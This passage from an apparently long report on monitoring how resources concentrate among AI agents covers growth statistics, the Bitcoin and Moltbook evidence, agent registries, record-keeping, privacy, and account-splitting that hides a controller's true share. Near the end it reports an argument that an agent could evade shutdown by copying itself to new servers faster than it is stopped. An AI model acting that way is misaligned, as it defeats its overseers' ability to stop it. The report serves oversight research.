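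Seven years later, Kondor, Bulatovic and colleagues (2021), in *The rich still get richer*, repeated the analysis on a Bitcoin network almost 100 times larger and on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. Many payments went to new addresses, whose size was zero. If the chance of receiving a payment is proportional to size raised to a positive power γ, those addresses could never receive one. The researchers therefore fitted γ only to payments received by addresses with some history.

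| What the address received | Best-fitting γ in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Payments from new partners, Bitcoin | 1 |
| Repeat payments from existing partners, Bitcoin | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Money, Bitcoin | 0.85 |
| Payments to ordinary addresses, Ethereum | 1.15, with a poor fit |
| Payments to smart contracts, Ethereum | mostly 0.85 |

The two Bitcoin figures that can be compared with 2014 had barely changed, despite several booms and crashes in between. But the exponent depends on what is counted. Repeat payments favoured the addresses with the most partners more than proportionally, while money didn't flow to the richest addresses in the same way. Dollars are the relevant measure for agent-held resources, but if agents behave like Bitcoin users, a monitor that counts transactions could report runaway concentration when one that counts dollars reports none.

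These exponents all describe addresses, not people or firms. If a user divides 1,000 bitcoins among 100 addresses and each address gains 1 bitcoin a month, the user gains 100 a month, about twice as much as the single address with 1,000 in the earlier example. If researchers could add up everything each user controls, they might therefore find that larger holders grow as fast as smaller ones in percentage terms, or even faster.

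## Telling a size advantage from luck and from lasting differences

A growth–size slope or an attachment exponent above 1 means that larger agents grow faster, but their size may not be the cause. They may have been lucky, or they may be better agents that became large by growing fast.

### The chance benchmark

Suppose identical agents start with equal balances, and each balance changes by its own random percentage every week. The log variance s² then rises from zero by σ² a week, where σ is the standard deviation of the weekly change in the natural logarithm of a balance. Holdings become roughly lognormal, and the Gini index of a lognormal distribution is

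G = erf(s/2),

where erf is the error function, which most spreadsheets include. With weekly shocks of 10 per cent, s² after a year is 52 × 0.1² = 0.52. That makes s about 0.72 and the Gini about 0.39, although no agent is better than another and size helps nobody.

| Typical weekly shock | Gini after 13 weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
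| 20% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

A Gini of 0.5 among year-old agents is therefore higher than luck alone would produce if weekly shocks are 10 per cent, and much lower if they are 20 per cent. For a large lognormal population, luck alone would produce a Herfindahl index of e^(s²)/n, or 1.68/n in the 10 per cent case. After a year, 1,000 identical agents would therefore have the same index as about 595 agents with equal holdings.

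A monitor can estimate σ from panel data after subtracting the average change across all agents, because a shock that affects all agents equally doesn't alter their shares. If the agents started with unequal resources, the monitor adds the variance of their starting log resources to the total.

Temporary swings, such as a customer's early payment, add to the measured σ but not to long-run inequality. If half of the weekly variance is temporary, the one-year benchmark falls from 0.39 to 0.28. Comparing changes over different time spans reveals these swings. If shocks are independent and permanent, eight-week changes have eight times the variance of one-week changes. A smaller multiple suggests that some movements reverse. A larger one suggests that agents that grew in one week also tended to grow in the next, which could result from either a size advantage or a lasting difference.

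In a small group, the benchmark is a range, because luck can produce very different Gini coefficients among just twenty agents. The monitor can simulate thousands of groups of the same size and count how many reach the observed coefficient.

### How better agents imitate a size advantage

The agents' average weekly growth rates may also differ. A standard deviation of one percentage point in those averages is only a tenth of the weekly luck and would be almost invisible in any single week. But luck partly cancels out over time while the differences accumulate, so the log variance after t weeks is tσ² + t²δ², where σ is the standard deviation of weekly luck and δ is that of the average growth rates. The Gini reaches 0.47 after one year, compared with 0.39 with luck alone, and 0.70 after two years, compared with 0.53.

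Larger agents in this population grow faster on average because many of them became large by growing fast. In a simpler case without luck, half the agents grow by 4 per cent a week and half by 2 per cent, all from $100. After 26 weeks the two groups hold $277 and $167, and a regression over the following week gives a slope β of about 1.04. After a year it gives 1.02. The apparent size advantage fades because the gap in balances keeps widening while the gap in growth rates stays the same. A β above 1 caused by a genuine size advantage wouldn't fade this way, so whether β fades is a useful clue among agents launched together.

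The same confusion affects payment records. Suppose one kind of agent attracts one customer a week and another kind attracts ten, regardless of how many they already have. After ten weeks they have about 10 and 100 customers. The agents with ten times as many customers also gain ten times as many new ones each week, so the attachment exponent γ comes out as 1, even though no customer chose an agent because of its size.

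Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, showed that this result is general. In his "fit gets richer" model, each node in a network has a fixed attractiveness and gains links at random, at a rate proportional to that attractiveness. If attractiveness varies widely, nodes with K links gain new ones, on average, at a rate proportional to K + 1, almost as they would if popularity itself attracted links. He confirmed this in a simulation of 400,000 nodes. Averaging the growth of nodes at each size therefore can't distinguish an advantage from size from fixed differences in attractiveness.

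Comparing nodes of the same age can distinguish a size advantage from lasting differences. If all nodes are alike and only popularity attracts links, nodes that arrived together should have similar histories and fairly similar totals. Golosovsky points out that papers of the same age in citation networks diverge much more than this, and that some "sleeping beauties" attract little notice for years before becoming widely cited, which favours lasting differences as an explanation. But differences in attractiveness alone don't explain the exponents of about 1.25 that several studies have measured for citations, so a size advantage and lasting differences may both affect citations.

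### Comparing an agent with itself

A natural way to remove lasting differences is to test whether the same agent grows faster when it holds more than usual. The analyst subtracts each agent's average growth and average log balance from its weekly figures, then estimates the slope of growth against log balance from what remains. The subtraction removes the effect of a better model, which raises the agent's growth by the same amount every week.

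Unfortunately, this method is biased in short panels. Consider an agent that has a lucky first week and an ordinary second one. It enters the second week with more money than in the first, and its growth in that week is below its own average, which includes the lucky week. Growth therefore seems to fall when the agent is larger. For a large number of identical agents whose true slope is 1, the estimate tends towards

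1 − 3/(T + 1),

where T is the number of periods over which the analyst measures growth. The result is 0 with two periods, 0.77 with twelve and 0.94 with fifty-two. Even a full year of weekly records could therefore hide a true β of 1.05.

Splitting the panel in half removes most of the bias. The bias roughly doubles when the panel is half as long, so the analyst can double the full-year estimate and subtract the average of the estimates from the two halves. In the example, this gives 2 × 0.943 − 0.889, or about 0.998. The corrected estimate varies more, and no correction helps if the agent changes. If its owner installs a better model in June, the agent will be larger and grow faster in the autumn than in the spring.

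### Returns on household wealth

Economists have used this kind of comparison to find out why rich households earn more on their money. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) followed Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after tax.

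Observable characteristics, including past wealth and exposure to risk, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a separate average for each person raised this to a half. If the remaining variation were pure luck, adding these averages would still raise the share explained, but only by about six percentage points with eleven years of returns. The personal averages had a standard deviation of about five points, so the differences were large as well as persistent. They appeared even in insured deposit accounts, where a taste for risk should not matter.

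Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied the full population of Sweden from 2000 to 2007. They estimated the return each household could expect from its mix of assets, rather than using the return it actually received. The expected return above the risk-free rate was about 4.5 to 5 per cent a year for households in the broad middle of the wealth distribution and 8.3 per cent for the richest 0.01 per cent. They attributed the difference mostly to the rich taking more market risk and found no sign of exceptional investment skill. Fagereng and colleagues give more weight to skill and information. Bach, Calvet and Sodini trace much of the disagreement to how each team valued private businesses.

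The Swedish result suggests that short records can mislead when we study agents. If larger agents take more risk, they will seem to have a size advantage in a rising market, but that apparent advantage may disappear when the market falls.

Bach and colleagues also compared twins and found that they earned similar expected returns, which suggests lasting differences between families or people. Yet the link between wealth and expected return was as strong within pairs of twins as in the whole population, which suggests that wealth itself has an effect. Twins are the closest human equivalent to copies of one agent, but their wealth wasn't randomly assigned, so a twin who enjoys risk may have become richer because of it.

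Lasting differences can cause a lot of concentration without any size advantage in returns. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which each household has its own persistent rate of return, with the spread taken from the Norwegian estimates. Without redistribution, the Gini index of wealth settled at about 0.63, and the top 1 per cent of households held about 24 per cent of the wealth. Households in the model also save more of their capital income than of their wages, so differences in returns are not the only cause of this concentration.

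### Equal balances and different histories

A monitor can also look for lasting differences directly. It takes agents that now hold about $1,000 and splits them into those that grew quickly over the past year and those that grew slowly. If growth depends only on the current balance, both groups should now grow at the same rate. If some agents are better, the past fast growers should keep growing faster.

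Their lead should still shrink, because past growth is partly luck. With weekly shocks of 10 per cent and lasting differences of one percentage point, only about a third of the variation in agents' average growth over a year comes from those differences. An agent that beat the others by three points a week would be expected to keep a lead of about one point. The averages would have a spread of 1.7 points instead of the true 1. Bach and colleagues warn about this kind of error when researchers average returns over a short panel. The monitor should also leave a week or two between the periods, since a temporary jump in the balance on the dividing date would raise growth before it and lower growth after it.

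An analyst can reverse the comparison to look for a size advantage, by checking whether agents with larger balances now grow faster than smaller ones with the same past growth. These agents differ in size only because they started with different amounts. If owners gave more starting money to the agents they trusted most, the comparison would again mix the effect of size with lasting differences between agents.

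### Windfalls

A monitor can separate the effect of an agent's wealth from that of its ability by studying money the agent receives for reasons unrelated to ability. Economists use inheritances and lottery prizes in this way to study how wealth affects people's work. *Heterogeneous earning responses to inheritance* (2022), for example, uses Norwegian data. For agents, a cloud provider might give promotional credits to accounts chosen by lottery, and a monitor could compare the winners with the other entrants.

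Suppose agents with $100 earn $5 a week, and some of them win another $100. If the winners then earn $10 a week, they still grow by 5 per cent and have no size advantage. If they earn $12, their growth rate has risen to 6 per cent, which suggests a size advantage. If they still earn $5, their growth rate has halved, and a shortage of money wasn't limiting their earnings. The monitor must not count the windfall itself as growth, and it should allow agents time to use the money.

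Many windfalls are less random than they look. A jump in a token's price enriches every agent that held it, but an agent's strategy may have led it to hold the token, and that strategy will also affect its later growth.

### Copies with random starting balances

The cleanest test is to run many copies of one agent, with the same model, instructions and tools, and assign each a starting balance at random. Since the copies are otherwise alike, any systematic difference in their growth rates must come from the balance. Alpha Arena and CEO-Bench, described earlier, can't be used to test this because every competitor started with the same sum.

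Luck determines how many copies the experiment needs. Suppose half start with $100 and half with $10,000, weekly shocks are 10 per cent, and the larger balance adds half a percentage point to weekly growth. After a year, that advantage amounts to 0.26 in natural logarithms, while luck has a standard deviation of 0.72. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

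2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.52 / 0.26² ≈ 120

copies. If the advantage were a full point a week, 30 would do. A twelve-week trial of the half-point advantage would need more than 500 per group. With 120 copies in each group, the larger balances alone would cost $1.2 million, so researchers might prefer smaller sums or a simulated market.

Repeating the experiment with several models would measure the size advantage and the lasting differences together. It would also show whether extra money helps a strong model more than a weak one. If it does, the two effects combined could concentrate resources faster than either alone.

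The copies must not interfere with each other. If all 240 pursue the same customers, one copy's gain is another's loss, and if they make identical trading decisions, chance would affect them all in the same way. The starting balances should also lie on both sides of any likely threshold, such as the cost of renting a second server. An experiment that used only $100 and $200 could miss an advantage that begins at $1,000.

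### Turnover at the top

A monitor that has only lists of the largest holders at different dates can still measure what fraction of the leaders remain. A high fraction doesn't by itself show that being large protects them, because luck also produces stable leaders. An agent with a big lead keeps it until it has enough bad luck to lose it.

If identical agents started equal, about 27 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent after one year would still be there after two. About 40 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent after two years would still be there after three. These figures don't depend on the size of the shocks. Turnover slows because each new year of luck matters less as past luck accumulates. Slowing turnover is therefore weak evidence that leaders are becoming entrenched.

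Lasting differences also slow turnover. With the one-point differences in weekly growth used above, the figure for the second year rises from 27 to about 40 per cent. Among 1,000 agents, this means that roughly four of the top ten stay in the top ten instead of three, a difference too small to detect. Looking at who replaces the leaders is more informative. If newcomers with better models regularly overtake large incumbents, any size advantage is too weak to hold them back.

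In *Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies* (2025), Venturini, García-Costa and colleagues examined the ten richest Bitcoin addresses at the end of each year from 2009 to 2023. If every address had been replaced each year, 150 different ones would have appeared. The actual number was clearly lower, so they conclude that the richest addresses tend to keep their place.

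That conclusion is reasonable, but it isn't good evidence of a size advantage. Luck wouldn't replace every address on the list each year, so 150 is the wrong benchmark. An address can also stay on the list by doing nothing, since unspent coins carry over from year to year. A wallet linked to Mt. Gox, an exchange that went bankrupt in 2014, has been in the top ten since 2011. Newer members are increasingly exchanges, which hold coins for many customers.

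Venturini and colleagues also report that the richest ten became richer relative to the rest of the network. They divide the average balance of the top ten by the average balance of all addresses. If the top ten held a constant 5 per cent of all coins while the number of addresses rose from 1 million to 100 million, this ratio would rise a hundredfold. A growing network could therefore produce the increase without any change in the top ten's share.

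*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on Moltbook. The researchers mapped who commented on whose posts each day and ranked agents by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from agents that receive attention. The leading agents' share of total PageRank fell sharply after the first few days, and the most influential agents changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only one post drew valid recommendations, and those disagreed with each other. Agents that can't name the leaders are unlikely to favour them because of their reputation, although a feed that ranks popular posts could still favour them.

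The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Bitcoin study ranks accumulated balances, while the daily Moltbook rankings start from zero each day. An agent could lead the forum for one day and keep all the followers it gained. Many Moltbook accounts also don't stay active long enough to lead for a second day. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.5 minutes. A monitor of agent-held resources should track turnover in both balances and new receipts, because the ranking by balance can stay stable while new money flows to different agents.

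### Early arrival on Moltbook

An early-arrival advantage is easy to mistake for a size advantage. Price and colleagues found a Gini index of 0.992 for the upvotes that accounts received and 0.601 for the posts they wrote. The chance benchmark for balances doesn't suit upvotes because they accumulate without being spent. A simple alternative gives every post an equal chance of receiving each vote, which would make the Gini for upvotes close to the 0.601 for posts. Differences in how much accounts wrote, plus independent luck, therefore can't explain the 0.992. Possible explanations include some accounts writing better posts, groups of accounts voting together, or a feed that promotes popular posts.

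Part of the 884-fold gap in average upvotes between the earliest and latest quarters of accounts exists because early accounts had more time to collect votes. Price and colleagues don't give a figure corrected for this. If votes arrived at a constant rate over the twelve days of data, time could explain the whole gap only if the latest quarter had been on the platform for less than 20 minutes on average, which is implausible.

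The median account had 21 upvotes in the earliest quarter and 1 in the latest. If the early accounts had eight days on average to collect upvotes and the late ones had one, correcting for time would reduce the gap in medians from 21-fold to less than threefold. The gap in averages would still be about 110-fold, mostly because of the few accounts that received nearly all the upvotes. For most accounts, arriving early may have brought little advantage beyond the extra time.

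Dividing each account's votes by how long it stayed active would correct too much. The earliest arrivals were active for 85 hours on average and the latest for 0.7 hours, but an operator may keep an account running because its posts do well, and posts can collect votes after the account goes inactive. Comparing the votes each account received in the 24 hours after its first post would be better. The eight months of activity that De Marzo and colleagues analysed would be long enough for this, if somebody recorded the vote counts repeatedly.

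Snapshots of other Moltbook measures have the same weakness. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's followers and its karma, a running reputation score, and interprets it as evidence that agents choose to follow accounts with a good record. Both totals grow with time and post quality, so they would be correlated even if no agent looked at karma.

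Even comparing accounts at equal ages would not remove the advantage of joining early. Moltbook had 4 posts on its first day and 7,899 on its sixth, so early posts had far less competition. This would help early accounts whether or not their first votes attracted more. The platform could isolate the effect of those first votes by adding a few votes to randomly chosen new posts and checking whether those posts then received more votes from others than other new posts did.

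## Records of the money, compute and accounts that agents hold

The tests for a size advantage need records that follow the same agents over time and show where their money came from. Such records are rare. Public ledgers show payments but not which agent made them, and the companies that know their customers keep the data private.

### The minimum record

A monitor needs one row per holder per period, with the ten fields in the table below. *Outside receipts* are what the holder takes in from parties that its controller doesn't control, excluding top-ups by its owner. The amounts should satisfy

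closing balance = opening balance + outside receipts + top-ups − spending − withdrawals.

Suppose an agent starts the week with $1,000. Customers pay it $300, its owner adds $500, it spends $250 on servers, and the owner withdraws $100. It ends the week with $1,450. Its balance has risen by 45 per cent, but it earned only $50 more than it spent, so its own growth was 5 per cent.

| Missing field | What goes wrong |
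|---|---|
| Holder | The monitor can't calculate growth or turnover, because it can't match rows from different weeks |
| Controller | The Herfindahl index and top shares are too low if one controller has several accounts |
| Underlying model | A better model looks like a size advantage |
| Start and end dates | Growth rates cover unequal periods, and young agents can't be compared with others of the same age |
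| Opening balance | The growth–size slope β and the attachment exponent γ have no measure of starting size |
| Outside receipts | γ can't be estimated, and earnings look the same as top-ups |
| Owner top-ups | β can be too high or too low, depending on which agents the owners favour |
| Spending | Agents with high receipts seem to grow even if their costs are higher still |
| Withdrawals | Profitable agents seem to stagnate, which lowers β if the large ones pay out most |
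| Closing balance | The Gini index, Herfindahl index, top shares, tail index and β all fail |

If only one amount is missing, the monitor can work it out from the equation. If an agent holds tokens whose price changes, its record needs an extra field for gains and losses on them, or a price rise will look like income.

Weekly rows for 1,000 agents would come to 52,000 a year, which fits in a spreadsheet. The difficulty is getting the data.

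### Money

Public blockchains are the best openly available source of data on balances. According to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), agents that transact on these blockchains typically control their own wallets and mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value. Anyone can look up what a wallet held on a past date, but the blockchain doesn't record which wallets belong to agents.

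Public registries partly link AI agents to the money they hold. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, lets each agent declare a wallet for payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 746 registered agents that advertised tools for other agents to use, and found only 605 different wallets among them. Of these wallets, 445 sent at least one transaction between January and the start of August. For agents without a separate wallet, the researchers used the owner's address, which may also hold the owner's own money. They counted transactions rather than balances, but recording the same wallets' balances each week would be an easy way to start tracking holdings over time.

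Payments from outside are harder to assign to a particular agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, traced payments to registered agents on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. A payment sent directly to a declared wallet identifies the agent only if no other agent has declared the same wallet. Other payments pass through an escrow contract, which holds the money until the job is done and may then pay an address other than the declared wallet. Of the 669 payment references found in reviews, 668 led to the same escrow contract. None of the addresses that agents used for escrow payouts was a declared wallet.

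Top-ups by owners are probably common. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a Chainalysis count of more than 138 million payments on Base and describes developers funding agents repeatedly. A wallet that refills every month may belong to an agent that earns nothing, so the monitor has to identify which addresses belong to the owner.

The controller of an account can also change while the balance stays the same. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes ERC-6551, a standard that gives a token its own account. If the token represents an agent, whoever buys it also gets everything in the account. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 registered agents moved to another wallet within about two weeks. Some of these moves may have been between wallets of the same person, but the record needs to list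 the controller for each period rather than a single controller for each agent.

There appears to be no census of the money that agents hold. The closest substitute is ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital*, an online counter of money in vaults, which are smart contracts that pool deposits and invest them. It tracks $12.23 billion in 3,875 vaults. ASPERN saw signs of automated management in 339 vaults holding $4.65 billion, but warns that an automated manager isn't necessarily an AI system. Another 2,257 vaults are either declared to be run by software or are on a platform built for that purpose, and they hold only $1.01 million. Agents could control anywhere from about $1 million to several billion dollars in these vaults, depending on how many of the undeclared managers are AI agents.

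ASPERN has examined control of only 499 of the vaults, or 13 per cent, but those vaults hold about 96 per cent of the money. This coverage is encouraging because the Herfindahl index and the largest holder's share depend mostly on large holders. A monitor with a small budget should start by tracing who controls the largest accounts.

Banks, card companies and payment firms know more about their customers, but their records are private and may show a spending limit instead of a balance. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets developers set a budget and an expiry time for each session in which an agent makes payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). AWS checks each payment against the budget before approving it.

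Limits and balances need separate columns for three reasons:

- Limits can add up to more money than exists. If ten agents may each spend $5,000 from an account that holds $20,000, their limits total $50,000. The monitor can scale each one down to $2,000 so that the total is right.
- A limit rises only when the owner or the owner's software raises it. A growth–size slope based on limits therefore describes how owners set budgets, not how much agents earn.
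- A limit may renew automatically. An agent with a $100 session budget can spend far more than $100 without a new human decision if the developer's software keeps opening new sessions.

Agents that spend through their users' own cards and logins are the hardest to count, because the bank's records show only purchases by the user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that user accounts separate the activities of AI systems only when those systems have different users. The tokens that software uses to log in to one service also don't identify the same agent at another. If a shopper lets an agent use their card, the card company needs a label on each of the agent's payments to tell them apart from the shopper's own.

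### Compute

Compute generally can't be stored. If an agent rents a processor for an hour and leaves it idle, it can't save that hour for the next day. But it can hold a right to use compute later, such as prepaid cloud credit, a reserved server or a daily quota of calls to an AI model.

A monitor can value an agent's right to use compute at the market price of renting the same compute for as long as the agent can use it without a new human decision. An agent that prepays 30 days on a server costing $2 an hour holds $1,440 of compute on the first day, $720 halfway through and nothing at the end. The purchase turns money into compute, so a record that covered only money would show a loss of $1,440 on the day of payment.

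A snapshot of prepaid compute also depends on how far each contract has run, so the monitor should record how much compute each agent used in every period, and calculate shares and growth rates from use as well as from the snapshot. It should record processor-hours, processor type and price separately, because if an agent doubles its hours while the price halves, the dollar value of its use stays the same.

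Quotas also need an adjustment, because a daily allowance of model use that the agent can't save or sell is worth at most what the same use would cost elsewhere, and less if the agent rarely needs it.

Cloud companies record each customer's use because they bill for it, but a bill doesn't show whether the server runs an agent or a website. Companies that run AI models for their users can generally see everything that goes into and comes out of the model, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains. But some of them promise business customers that they will keep no logs, or delete them after a short time.

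Public figures describe the supply of compute better than its use. Wu estimates from company filings that 11 listed Bitcoin miners have committed about 2,700 megawatts of power capacity to AI, but finds no public source that tracks the shift across the whole industry. Supply figures can also be badly inflated. The processor marketplace io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, including fake sign-ups from 2024, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Even accurate supply figures would not show which agents use the compute, and there appears to be no census of compute held by agents.

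Existing oversight of cloud companies has other aims, such as limiting the risk of many financial firms depending on the same provider. For that purpose, European supervisors designated 19 critical technology providers, including cloud companies, in late 2025 under a law on the resilience of financial firms. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest, as an option for further study, that compute providers could look for large deployments of agents and ask the customer for proof of measures such as identifiers and activity logs. A reporting rule aimed at concentration would have to cover at least the customer, the number of processor-hours, their price, and whether an agent decides how to use those hours.

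### Accounts and agent identifiers

Account access is harder to add up. Ten email accounts have no obvious price, and most of a trading account's value is the money in it, which the monitor should already have counted. It is more practical to count accounts by type and record what each one allows, such as how many messages or orders it can send a day.

The companies that provide these accounts may not know which agent is using them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and information such as past incidents and links to any instances that this one created or that created it.

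A panel would depend on those links, because without them an agent that started a new session every morning would look like 365 short-lived agents a year. The links would also let a monitor add up what an agent and its sub-agents hold. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests using IDs to connect sub-agents to the agent that created them when each sub-agent carries out part of a harmful task.

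These connections are hard to make. In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues warned that there was no way to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent. They also noted that a user can replace an agent with another that has the same instructions and memory. A monitor should probably treat the replacement as the same holder, or it will record one failure and one new agent when little has changed.

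An ID is also useless if agents can use one another's. The recipient has to check that nobody altered the ID, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures help with these checks, but the recipient must still trust that the author entered correct information.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs and see most value in areas such as financial transactions. They think that agents without IDs should keep access to services, but a controller who wanted to hide a large position could then use agents without IDs.

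### What agent registries show

Xiong and colleagues studied all 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. Each registration can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
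| Valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini of agents per wallet | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents registered in batches | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registrations, or 7 per cent, had both a valid file and a service endpoint (an address where other software can reach the agent). The paper's abstract calls these endpoints live, but the count is of endpoints that agents declared, so fewer may have worked. When ASPERN contacted 2,208 computers that host agents, only 278 answered.

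The Gini coefficients measure how unevenly agents, not money, are distributed across wallets. A wallet with 1,000 unused registrations therefore counts as a larger holder than a wallet with one agent and $1 million.

Wallets and controllers also do not always match one to one. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The low Gini on BNB Smart Chain does not prove that control is widely spread either, because more than three-quarters of the agents there with usable descriptions followed one of two templates. Those agents could belong to thousands of customers using the same tool or to a few operators with thousands of wallets.

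Early registrations on Ethereum were even more concentrated. Liu reports that the first 10,000 took less than eight hours and belong to 394 wallets, with a Gini coefficient of 0.863. The largest wallet has 779 agents, and the top ten have 51.4 per cent of the agents. These figures imply an effective number of owners between about 20 and 36, which is far from a monopoly. Liu's data set is free to use and lists each agent's owner. It contains no balances, but researchers could look them up on the ledger.

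Reviews don't help to separate working agents from unused registrations. Xiong and colleagues report that, on each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Posting a review typically cost less than 6 cents.

Even the number of registered agents is uncertain. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains in August 2026, including 29,172 on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base. Those two figures are lower than Xiong and colleagues' counts for May, possibly because Jin and colleagues took totals from a registry's public interface, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the registrations from the blockchains.

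ASPERN's counts are even less stable. Its *Where the agent-managed capital sits* shows 688,068 registrations, while the page with the vault totals shows 1,680,013. The number of registrations with a readable description differs much less, at 202,549 and 205,795. The page with more registrations shows far fewer addresses that have ever made a payment, 37,530 compared with 572,437. Both are running totals, which should never fall, so ASPERN must have changed what it counts.

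Most new registrations are evidently poor evidence of how many agents are working, and empty accounts raise the Gini coefficient. A monitor would do better to track the balances of a fixed group of active agents and add new agents as separate groups by launch date.

### When agents can fund themselves

The same records would show which agents still depend on their owners' money. Qu and colleagues call an agent economically self-sustained if it controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs:

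revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

In the minimum record, this means that an agent's outside receipts at least match its spending over a long enough period. An agent that took in $300 and spent $250 in one week meets this condition for that week, but a single week could be luck.

Published figures suggest that breaking even is difficult. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a separate AI model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The payments that Xiong and colleagues could assign to agents on Base were much smaller. Over about three months, the median agent received $0.70 and the average was $16.74. These figures leave out escrow payments and payments to shared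 wallets, so some agents may earn considerably more.

Qu and colleagues identify several remaining obstacles. Small errors build up over long tasks, and agents that change their own methods may get worse at things they could already do. Researchers also lack good tests that measure revenue and costs together.

A profitable agent may still depend on one server or on an account that requires proof of identity, and closing that account would stop the agent whatever its balance. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could keep running by starting copies on new servers faster than anyone shut them down. If an agent with $1,000 gave $400 to a copy, its own balance would fall by 40 per cent, but the two together would still hold $1,000. A record that didn't link the copies would therefore make the money look less concentrated than it was.

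### Privacy and aggregate reporting

Detailed records of agents can reveal almost as much as records of their users. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use agent records for excessive surveillance, and that a few cloud companies could end up monitoring much of society. Businesses also have reasons to keep their agents' revenue and customers secret. These objections apply less to aggregate reports, which give totals instead of individual balances.

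Some of the statistics can be computed from totals alone. The Herfindahl index, for example, is the sum of squared holdings divided by the square of total holdings. Suppose one provider reports total holdings of $1,000 and a sum of squares of 100,000, while another reports $3,000 and 900,000. The combined index is 1,000,000/4,000² = 0.0625, the same as if 16 holders had equal amounts.

The growth–size slope requires five totals from each provider: the number of agents, the sum of their log starting balances, the sum of their log end balances, the sum of the squared log starting balances, and the sum of each agent's log starting balance times its log end balance. The tail index requires only two, the number of holders above an agreed threshold and the sum of the logarithms of the ratio of each of their holdings to that threshold. The Gini requires more detail, such as the number of holders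 and their total holdings in each of many size bands. Measuring turnover requires a code that identifies each holder from one period to the next.

Totals can hide a controller who uses several providers. If the largest account at the first provider, with $300, and the largest at the second, with $900, belong to the same controller, the true index is 0.096, equivalent to about ten holders instead of 16. Providers could detect this by using one shared code for each controller, but shared codes make it easier to identify people.

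Totals can also reveal more than a provider intends. The first provider's two figures imply that its largest customer holds between $100 and $316. Chan, Ezell and colleagues mention *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise to a statistic to obscure the effect of any single record. This works badly for the largest holder's share, because noise that hides that holder's balance also hides its growth.

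Reporting above a threshold is more promising. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues cite this precedent. Providers could publish totals for all agents and confidentially give a regulator the names and balances of holders with more than, say, $1 million. The regulator could then calculate the largest holders' shares without receiving the names of most people's agents. The rule would miss a controller who kept many accounts just below the threshold, unless providers also checked whether smaller accounts had the same controller.

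## Grouping accounts under one controller and removing circular payments

Splitting money across many small accounts can keep a controller under a reporting threshold and make a concentrated market look equal. Payments among those accounts can also look like income from customers. A monitor therefore has to work out which accounts share a controller and then remove the payments within each group.

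### What splitting does to each statistic

In the earlier example, nine agents hold $10 each and a tenth holds $110. If the tenth agent spreads its money evenly over eleven accounts, the records show twenty accounts with $10 each. The Gini falls from 0.45 to 0, the Herfindahl index (HHI) from 0.325 to 0.05 and the largest share from 55 to 5 per cent, even though the tenth agent still controls $110.

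If a holder splits a share q equally among m accounts, its contribution to the HHI falls from q² to m × (q/m)² = q²/m. In this example, the large holding's contribution falls from 0.3025 to 0.0275, and the nine small agents contribute the other 0.0225.

Splitting a balance across accounts always lowers the HHI but can raise or lower the Gini. If the tenth agent keeps $100 in its main account and puts $1 in each of ten others, the HHI falls to 0.273, but the Gini rises to 0.65 because the split adds ten nearly empty accounts.

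Treating two accounts with shares a and b as one holder adds 2ab to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Combining two accounts with 20 per cent each therefore adds 0.08, while combining two with 1 per cent each adds only 0.0002. Small accounts still matter if there are enough of them. Two hundred accounts with 0.1 per cent each contribute 0.0002 to the HHI when counted separately and 0.04 when counted as one holder.

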